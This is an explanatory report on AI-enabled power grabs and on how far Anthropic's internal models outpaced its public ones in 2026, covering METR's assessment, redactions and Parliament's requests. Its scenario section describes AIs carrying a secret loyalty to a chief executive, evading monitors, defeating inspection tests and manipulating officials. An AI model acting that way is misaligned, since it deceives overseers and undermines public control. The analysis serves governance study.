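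| Outgrowing the state | A company with a monopoly grows faster than the rest of the economy until it owns most of it | Irrelevant, and the company might never break the law |

Disclosing internal models would therefore do little against some of these dangers. Davidson told Filan that it might be completely legal in the United States to program military robots to follow only the President's instructions. People who wanted to prevent that would need to change the law, and they could start without learning any company's secrets.

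### The chief executive's story, stage by stage

The AI Futures Project's story combines exclusive access with a hidden loyalty. It assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend but can't reliably check what goals an AI has. Kastner acknowledges some tension between these assumptions, because a developer who can't check an AI's goals will struggle to tell whether the training worked. In the story, OpenBrain also leads its American rivals by three to six months.

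In July 2027 the chief executive fears that the government will push him aside once it understands what AI can do. He asks a private version of Agent-3, which refuses no requests and keeps no record of conversations, whether he could make the company's AIs loyal to him. Hardly anyone could notice this. The best chance to notice came earlier, when somebody gave him a model without the monitoring that applied to everyone else, or did not object to his having it.

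In August he orders his copy of Agent-3 to go ahead. It needs more access than he has, so he asks a few submissive employees in the security and alignment teams to help, on the pretext of a confidential investigation into spies. Those employees are the last people with a good opportunity to stop him, and any of them could ask for a second signature or tell a colleague. But OpenBrain has just discovered real spies, the teams hardly talk to each other, and the request sounds plausible. The AI monitors that would normally alert staff to suspicious activity don't detect this. When Agent-4 comes into use, it appears to follow the company's rules while serving him.

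In the autumn, the President sets up an oversight committee, which takes away the chief executive's special access, but by then he no longer needs it. Some committee members consider seizing more power, and Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Human researchers on the alignment team might still notice Agent-4 passing its loyalty on to Agent-5, but this would be hard because Agent-4 is better at AI research than they are.

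Early in 2028 the government merges the rival projects into OpenBrain. The rivals' chief executives, who dislike OpenBrain's chief executive, suspect that Agent-5 has a hidden loyalty and win permission to have their own AIs inspect it. Agent-5 recognises the tests and defeats them. The executives remain suspicious, and they are right about the danger. The government hears them out, but they cannot produce evidence, and officials put their suspicion down to envy.

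Later that year Agent-5 spreads through the economy and helps to develop autonomous weapons that have flaws the Pentagon fails to find. It also gives the chief executive better advice than it gives his competitors and quietly favours him on social media. An ally wins the presidency and appoints him a special adviser, and over time he replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him. He could use the weapons to stage a coup but sees no need. Eventually everyone knows that he is in charge, and people joke about it at first and later accept it.

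He needs secrecy in the summer of 2027, when a single employee could ruin the plan. Secrecy still matters in 2028, because proof of the loyalty might persuade the government to stop using Agent-5. Once the country depends on Agent-5, exposure would no longer be enough to remove him.

The project's members guess that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over. They think the chance is higher if it includes takeovers by a small group acting together.

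In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's story, readers argued most about the political part. One reader doubted that subtle manipulation could achieve so much. This reader thought TikTok could never have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power, and expected the losers to notice that something was wrong. Kastner replied that the chief executive starts out with power and prestige, and that the AI knows what every politician wants and can influence all of them in a coordinated way. The reader then learned that *AI 2027* rates Agent-5 as "wildly superhuman" at politics, and agreed that an AI like that would probably succeed. Their disagreement was therefore about how good at politics an AI can become. The story also requires the AI to influence both large groups and particular individuals. Another participant saw plenty of research on nudging large groups, but no evidence that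 an AI could get particular individuals to do particular things.

### Who might stop it

A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up sales revenue, but Stix and colleagues argue that reaching human-level AI first may be worth more. Forethought expects companies to keep selling AI but to hold back the most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, and release the others months late. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to put Mythos Preview on general sale fits this prediction quite well. Pressure to sell also does nothing to prevent a hidden loyalty. In Kastner's scenario, the chief executive needs Agent-5 to be in use everywhere, so every sale helps him.

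Competitors are a more serious obstacle. Kastner concedes that acting alone would be harder for a small group if several companies stayed close together. Forethought thinks the number of leading developers will probably fall as costs rise, but lists reasons it might not. Its data on the most expensive models include four groups up to 2020 and more than twenty since. Newcomers can imitate the leaders cheaply or steal from them, and growing profits attract more companies.

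Forethought's main reply is that a small lead could become a huge one. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. Roughly three years separated GPT-2, which could barely keep to a subject, from ChatGPT. The leader could then extend its advantage by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their work. But the same estimate leaves a 60% chance of slower progress, in which case competitors a few months behind would still have models good enough to audit the leader's. Secrecy weakens this protection, because competitors who don't know how far behind they are have less reason to hurry or to raise the alarm.

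Leaks are better protection against a hidden model than against a hidden loyalty. One leaked memo exposes Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, but in Kastner's story there may be no incriminating memo, and the employees who helped don't know what they were helping with. Kastner considers whether accomplices would help the chief executive. They could reach more of the company's systems and would leave fewer colleagues likely to report the plot, but powerful AI might make them unnecessary. All this applies once AI does most of the research. Such a plot would be much harder to keep secret while a company still needs hundreds of people to build a model.

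Boards have the formal power to dismiss a chief executive. Kastner recalls that OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit structure partly because they feared an AI dictatorship. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, warned in an email against any structure that would let one person become a dictator if they chose to. OpenAI's board did dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The threat worked because the company needed its staff. A chief executive with an AI workforce would have no staff to call on for support, but also none who could threaten to leave in protest at an abuse of power. Forethought wants boards to have the same access to AI as the executives they supervise, and wants the AI to refuse to help executives escape that supervision. Investors may be less of a check than boards. Forethought expects them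 to put vast sums into the leading project in the hope of future income, and they could object to a plot only if they discovered it.

A government can break up a company, seize its computers or arrest its leaders. Forethought replies that antitrust cases take years, that some legal systems allow monopolies as long as they don't behave anticompetitively, and that a chief executive can delay laws by lobbying and hide economic power in subsidiaries. In one of its examples, the government tries to break up an AI company, and the chief executive has robots build thousands of small drones and takes over the capital. This reply is too pessimistic about how fast a state can move. In Kastner's scenario, the President uses emergency powers to shut down several companies' projects within months, although he acts on bad advice from a committee under Agent-5's influence. Kastner thinks a sufficiently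 concerned government should be able to stop insiders from giving AIs a hidden loyalty, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AIs from developing harmful goals by themselves.

The plotter also has to trust the AI. From outside, an AI that serves a chief executive looks the same as one that is using him and will later turn on him. Kastner hopes this might deter people, but someone reckless or overconfident might go ahead anyway. A participant in *AI-enabled coups*, a forum discussion of Forethought's report, thinks this would make matters worse, because a person who attempts such a coup has to let AI seize power on their behalf and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. An AI with goals of its own would then have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself.

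### When people know but cannot act

Kastner also outlines a version of the takeover in which the AI has no hidden loyalty. The chief executive shapes the document that describes how the company's AI should behave, and leaves it vague about whose wishes come first in a conflict. Some employees notice, but they are either loyal to him or don't believe they have the power to intervene. Publishing the document would help only if one of its readers could force the company to change it.

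Singh's theory of coups suggests that how information spreads matters as well as who receives it. An official who learns of a danger in a confidential briefing doesn't know whether colleagues would support a challenge to the company and, like soldiers during a coup, may stay quiet as a result. After a public disclosure, everyone knows that the others know too, which makes joint resistance easier. But people resist mainly by refusing to work or obey. Forethought warns that strikes and civil disobedience may achieve little once AI can replace the people who take part, so disclosure would have to come before then.

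It also matters which part of the state receives the information. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. A company that reports only to the President may give a would-be autocrat an early view of the most useful tools, while the legislature and the courts know nothing about them.

Many of Forethought's proposals therefore give other people some power. Developers would share AI capabilities, not just information about them, with the board, large numbers of employees, outside auditors and legislators from several parties. Large training projects would need approval from more people than smaller ones. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person would command enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to a takeover. It still expects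 them to reduce the risk substantially, because one person can't remove them all and some leaders may think of seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity.

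## How far the public lagged behind Anthropic's internal models in 2026

The routes to power that Forethought and Apollo Research describe become more plausible the further a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Outsiders can usually only guess at this gap, but they can estimate it for Anthropic in 2026 because METR's November 2026 assessment included test scores for both internal and public models. METR dated each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

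### Dates inside and outside the company

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, the first model in METR's series of internal models, on 24 February. The best Claude model on sale at the time was Opus 4.6, released on 5 February. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations. The general public did not get a model of the same class until 9 June, 15 weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) identifies the public model as Claude Fable 5. It came with safeguards against use in risky areas such as cybersecurity, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026).

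The public lost access again later in June, when Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export control order (iTnews, *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*). On 26 June the US government let some American companies use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). A government can therefore abruptly lengthen the public's lag behind a company's internal models, provided the company's own staff keep their access.

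Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed another unreleased model, under the name Model 2. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report had covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it left out Mythos Preview, which staff received that month. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the 186-page August report with a lot of new information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) refers to the "July 15th models", which suggests that the August report described what the company had on that date, a few weeks before it was published. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Because "Model 2" is a placeholder, outsiders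 may not recognise the model if Anthropic later sells it under another name.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who gains or loses access |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | The public gets it |
| 24 February | Mythos Preview, early version | Most Anthropic employees get it |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Selected organisations get it, and the public can read about it |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public gets it |
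| Later in June | Mythos-class models | Customers lose them; some US companies regain Mythos on 26 June |
| August | Model 2 | Nobody new, but the public learns that it exists |
| Late September | Model 4 | Most Anthropic employees get it |

The date for Model 4 comes from Brinton's forum post *If it's not safe for the public*, which draws on METR's chart. Anthropic also treats internal access as a separate milestone. A graph of programmers' output in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks both when staff got Mythos Preview and when it was released.

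### AECI and the acceleration estimate

The scores on METR's chart are AECI scores, from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine results from many benchmarks into a single number. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, which gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

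score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. The scale has no maximum, but it becomes unreliable when models get nearly full marks on even the hardest benchmarks, and Anthropic's benchmarks are approaching that point.

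AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the group. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so nobody can compare AECI directly with Epoch's published scores. AECI scores also change between Anthropic's own documents. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations instead of the previous 25, and that all the older models' scores changed slightly.

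METR estimated that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. This interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

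When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested the estimates might differ because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was.

Most of the METR team still concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence they relied on. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Measuring progress on well-specified tasks may also overstate the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found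 an earlier speed-up, around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024, that was also concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be making individual researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, estimates the size of this effect in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, methods have to contribute three. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. New methods require both researchers and experiments, and if these matter equally, output grows with the square root of researchers' labour. Labour would then have to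 rise four- to ninefold. Because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. In the spring, 130 employees had put the figure for Mythos Preview at about four. METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence, and they match Cotra's estimate less closely than they appear to. Anthropic had calculated in April that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift its staff were then reporting, or roughly 40-fold, so a 12-fold uplift would be far too small to double progress.

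Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. In an early November filing for investors, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment to mean that the company had already met it.

### What the public models alone suggest

People who knew only about the released models had good reason to doubt that progress had permanently sped up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis written in the spring, read scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview off Anthropic's graph. At the old pace, those eight points would have taken about six months. Anthropic's estimate of how much the trend had steepened depended on where it assumed the change began. If the change began at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began at Opus 4.6,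 growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of more than four, but that estimate depended almost entirely on one model.

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and returned to the old trend. According to Anthropic figures that a reader quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The article itself concluded that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

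Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that in November the public models' scores could still be explained by one jump at Mythos and otherwise the old rate of progress. The internal models' scores do not fit that explanation, because they kept rising at the faster pace. Including the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old pace, a small increase that greatly changes what to expect next. After a single jump, Anthropic's models would stay a fixed distance above the old trend, whereas at 1.9 times the old pace they would move another 14 points above it every year.

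Even specialists had expected a smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

### From points to months

Brinton compared the internal and public scores day by day from late February to late September and found an average gap of about 5 AECI points. The average is 5.4 if it accounts for the period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable.

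Dividing the 5-point gap by the number of points Anthropic gains in a year converts it into time. At the old pace of 15.5 points a year, 5 points take 0.32 years, or nearly four months. At 1.9 times that pace, they take 0.17 years, or two months. The first figure measures the progress the public is missing by how long it would once have taken. The second is closer to how long the public actually waits, because Anthropic now needs roughly that long to gain 5 points.

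| Assumed pace | Points a year | Time to gain 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace, lower estimate | 13.6 | 4.4 months |
| Old pace | 15.5 | 3.9 months |
| 1.4 times 15.5 (all developers included) | 21.7 | 2.8 months |
| 1.5 times 15.5 (low end of METR's interval) | 23.3 | 2.6 months |
| 1.9 times 15.5 (METR's main estimate) | 29.5 | 2.0 months |
| 2.8 times 15.5 (high end of METR's interval) | 43.4 | 1.4 months |

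The old pace is uncertain. Anthropic's later estimate of 13.6 points a year came from only eight models, and 1.9 times that pace gives a lag of 2.3 months instead of two. The slopes also date from the spring, while Brinton's gap comes from a chart that METR published in November. Anthropic changed its set of evaluations in between. Converting the gap into months works only if a point means about the same in both sets and scores rise roughly in a straight line.

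The lag is also more uneven than an average shows. It shrinks when Anthropic releases a model and jumps when staff get a better one. The public waited 15 weeks between Mythos Preview's arrival inside the company and the release of Fable 5, nearly twice the two-month estimate, while the selected organisations waited only six weeks. METR's dates start when most employees have a model, so they leave out any earlier period when only a restricted group could use it.

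Staff may have an advantage even when the public has the same model. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users have. AECI compares the models and does not measure this difference in computing power.

### Comparison with AI 2027

Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration METR found is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, but the release lag hid much less progress than it does in the story. In *AI 2027*, the public waits four months for a smaller version of Agent-3, which is not much longer than the 15-week wait for Fable 5. But by June in the story, OpenBrain's research on methods is so fast that a three-month delay hides two and a half years of ordinary progress. If Anthropic's methods were improving two to three times as fast as before, as Cotra assumes, the wait for Fable 5 hid about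 seven to ten months of ordinary progress.

Anthropic was also more open about Mythos Preview than OpenBrain is about Agent-2, which it hides from the public altogether.

### Glimpses of unreleased models

In the autumn of 2026 the public saw some of what unreleased Anthropic models could do. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, which Anthropic published on 16 October, described how an internal model had taken less than half an hour to trace the unexplained "seed" numbers behind American cryptography standards to an ordinary random number generator. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, with a research system running on a non-public Anthropic model, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). On 2 December Anthropic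 published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model had found it, as the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that found it, so these results are unusually solid evidence of capabilities that Anthropic had not released. But each shows only one thing that a model can do, and the people with access chose which results to publish. A proof also gives little evidence of how the same model behaves when it has permission to change a company's code. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof shows that people outside the company can have access to an unreleased model, since a startup was able to use one that the public could not.

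### What Anthropic said about holding models back

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay announcing several delays. News reports disagree about which of them is the six-week delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that it applies to a model's release. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, report that it applies to pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. Rojas adds that Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining in November. Rojas and Gangwar are probably right, because the passage on releases that Johnson quotes from the essay gives no length for the pause.

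Amodei also said that Anthropic had held back existing models. It had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not good enough. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while the company continued testing and improved its monitoring.

Postponing pretraining doesn't change the current release lag, because nobody has the model yet. Pausing releases widens the lag for as long as staff keep using models that customers can't have. Limiting internal use narrows the gap between most employees and the public, but it leaves a restricted group further ahead of both. METR's dating method would not capture that group's lead, because it doesn't date a model until most employees can use it.

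Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait, which Johnson describes as an experiment, before it uses a new model to improve future ones. The wait gives staff time to notice problems before a model influences its successors. But it is much shorter than the estimated release lag, so a model could still help build the next one well before the public can use it.

### Google DeepMind and other developers

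Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not significantly accelerated. This is the main evidence against assuming that every leading company has sped up as Anthropic has. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

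Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if AI's contribution grew quickly during the autumn, or if it mostly offset slower gains from other sources. For the period up to October, the report deserves more weight than the interview because it is based on measurements. But those measurements come from Google's own index, which outsiders can't compare with AECI.

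Much less is known about the release lag at other companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them. The access that Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR for its pilot study does not show how far their internal models were ahead of the public ones. OpenAI's six-month lag with GPT-4 was in 2023. On 26 June 2026 the company released another new model only to chosen customers, so most people had to wait longer. Kokotajlo's estimate of three to nine months covers the whole industry, but it is an informed guess. Without dated scores for other companies' internal models, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's lag is typical.

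## The evidence Anthropic withheld from readers and Parliament

Outsiders can estimate Anthropic's release lag only because the company let METR study its internal records. METR published its findings on 5 November 2026, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the missing material, and Anthropic refused.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

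METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's account of its methods, their effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and employees' use of AI. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR also lists metrics on the main stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access "unprecedented", but according to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests.

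Published accounts seem to conflict on whether METR could use unreleased models. Brinsa writes that METR neither requested nor received access to them. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a METR team working in Anthropic's offices with the company's own tools. METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and could read the model's reasoning during its ten business days of access.

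These accounts probably describe three different projects. METR tested Mythos 5.1 for the model's system card, which included METR's summary. The team in the offices has "employee-like access", which Anthropic announced on 15 October for METR's risk assessments. The study of how fast Anthropic was progressing relied on records and interviews. METR could have asked for more, since four companies had already let it use their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

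METR could not rerun the benchmarks without the models, so its comparison of internal and public models depends on scores that Anthropic supplied. Even for Mythos 5.1, METR's own tests only supplemented information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

METR took no money from Anthropic for the study but accepted free tokens (free use of Anthropic's models), and used most of them to analyse data. This is not unusual for METR, whose home page lists several AI companies that have given it access and tokens. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work.

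METR's need for access may compromise its independence more than free tokens do. It acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator without access has little to publish, so even one that takes no payment has a reason to soften its criticism.

Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so it could only tell readers that Anthropic had cancelled the check. If Anthropic had redacted a finding instead, METR would have known what it was and might have been able to hint at its importance.

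### What the redactions removed

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's consent. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

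The evidence METR could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out.

The redacted report gives readers benchmark scores to support METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but much less evidence for its judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted report, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this judgement. The remaining text includes a few conflicting remarks from interviews. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably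 the biggest factor.

Readers also cannot easily judge whether the acceleration will continue. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis may be the most important part of the report for a government deciding whether to intervene, because the published scores cover only past progress.

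Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but the redacted evidence isn't clear proof. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain too. METR's own estimate remained very uncertain even with all of this evidence.

Anthropic wanted to keep the missing details from competitors, who could use them to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, made the same argument on X and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers will find it hard to judge how many of the redactions this argument justifies, because they do not know how specific the missing passages were. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its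 judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### A missing survey answer

Two of METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outsider can find with access to private material. In May 2026, METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how employees used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one when it summarised the results.

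People who see only a survey's totals can hardly notice such a mistake. It was small, but so was the sample, which METR thought too small to show much about the risk. METR also criticised how Anthropic framed the survey and its coarse answer options.

METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim, and that it would probably have disagreed with the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the claim anyway because, since Opus 4.6's release, METR's own evaluations had suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. If Anthropic had kept Opus 4.6 to itself, the absence of public reports would have provided no reassurance.

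METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR reported that this was probably happening at Anthropic.

Anthropic planned to correct the February report, so METR wrote two reviews, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that accounted for the expected changes. Because METR published both, readers can still find out about the original mistake.

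### The two versions of the August Risk Report

METR received both a private and a public version of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors on 14 August.

Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two times, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR took one leading indicator from the private version and calculated that it implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by saying the speed-up was about double.

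The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so calling it false would go too far. But it hid how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far too small to measure reliably, but it matters because a doubling is also Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Readers of the public version had little reason to ask whether the company should already be preparing to cross that threshold, as readers of the private version could have done in August. The public got the fuller account only in November, nearly twelve weeks after Benzinga's article.

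To its credit, Anthropic chose to show METR the private version. It had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR was still able to reveal the discrepancy. This kind of outside check works only while the company lets reviewers publish findings that embarrass it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group that helps choose the company's directors, can also request an external review of a risk report. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, the Trust had not done so.

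### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November, the MP Liam Byrne wrote to Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland. Byrne chairs the House of Commons committee that covers business, innovation, science and trade. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), he gave Anthropic until 4 December to hand over the unredacted METR report or justify each redaction separately.

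On the day of the deadline, White (2026) refused to give the committee either the report or the omitted information. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious, but that the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Byrne had asked for an explanation of each redaction, but White gave a single explanation for all of them. White conceded the main drawback: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Anthropic regarded this as a trade-off, which it was still assessing.

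White also pointed out that Amodei had called for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. This makes the refusal harder to defend. A government could not enforce such a limit without measuring how fast AI was improving and how much of the improvement came from AI itself. METR had tried to measure this, and Anthropic was withholding much of METR's findings.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, for a confidential copy by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

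White's argument is much weaker against the new request, because competitors could use the information only if it leaked from the committee. Anthropic may well worry about leaks, since politicians and their staff are not trained to protect trade secrets. It may also worry that agreeing once would encourage other legislatures to ask. But White did not raise either concern in the letter.

Byrne phrased both parts of the exchange as requests, and in his second letter he wrote only that he "would be grateful" for a copy. His committee could instead formally order someone to produce the report, because the standing orders of the House of Commons allow select committees that oversee government departments to "send for persons, papers and records".

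Enforcing such an order would be difficult. A committee cannot punish anyone itself. It can report a refusal to the whole House, which can declare it a contempt, but the House has not fined anyone since 1666. In 2019 the House found the political strategist Dominic Cummings in contempt for refusing to appear before a committee, but only admonished him.

A foreign company is even harder to compel. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, declined repeated invitations from a Commons committee in 2018 and faced no legal penalty. Later that year, the same committee obtained internal Facebook documents by ordering the head of a small American software company to hand over his copies while he was visiting London. Byrne's committee could probably summon White in a similar way, but it is doubtful that this would produce the report, because Anthropic need not keep a copy in Britain.

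### A subpoena from Congress

The US Congress has more power over Anthropic, an American company. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena it. Mowshowitz supports the idea and wants legislators to ask for the full METR report and everything else that Anthropic and Amodei know. Refusing to comply with a valid subpoena is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, though the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

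A subpoena could also cover more than METR's report. Congress could ask how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, which METR never got to check. It could question employees under oath about the August report, including who chose the public wording.

In *AI 2027*, Congress subpoenas OpenBrain only after a whistleblower leaks a memo. The real Congress has grounds to act without a leak, because legislators already know from METR's public conclusions that the evidence exists and roughly what it concerns. But a committee would have to agree to issue the subpoena, and Anthropic would lose control over who saw the material. Members of Congress have constitutional immunity for what they say in debate, so they could not be sued for reading trade secrets aloud in the chamber.

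### The terms for embedded evaluators

Anthropic's alternative to publishing all the evidence is to let outside evaluators see it and tell everyone else what they conclude. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

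The six METR employees with this access are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company under agreed terms. They have Anthropic's equipment and a workspace in its offices. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

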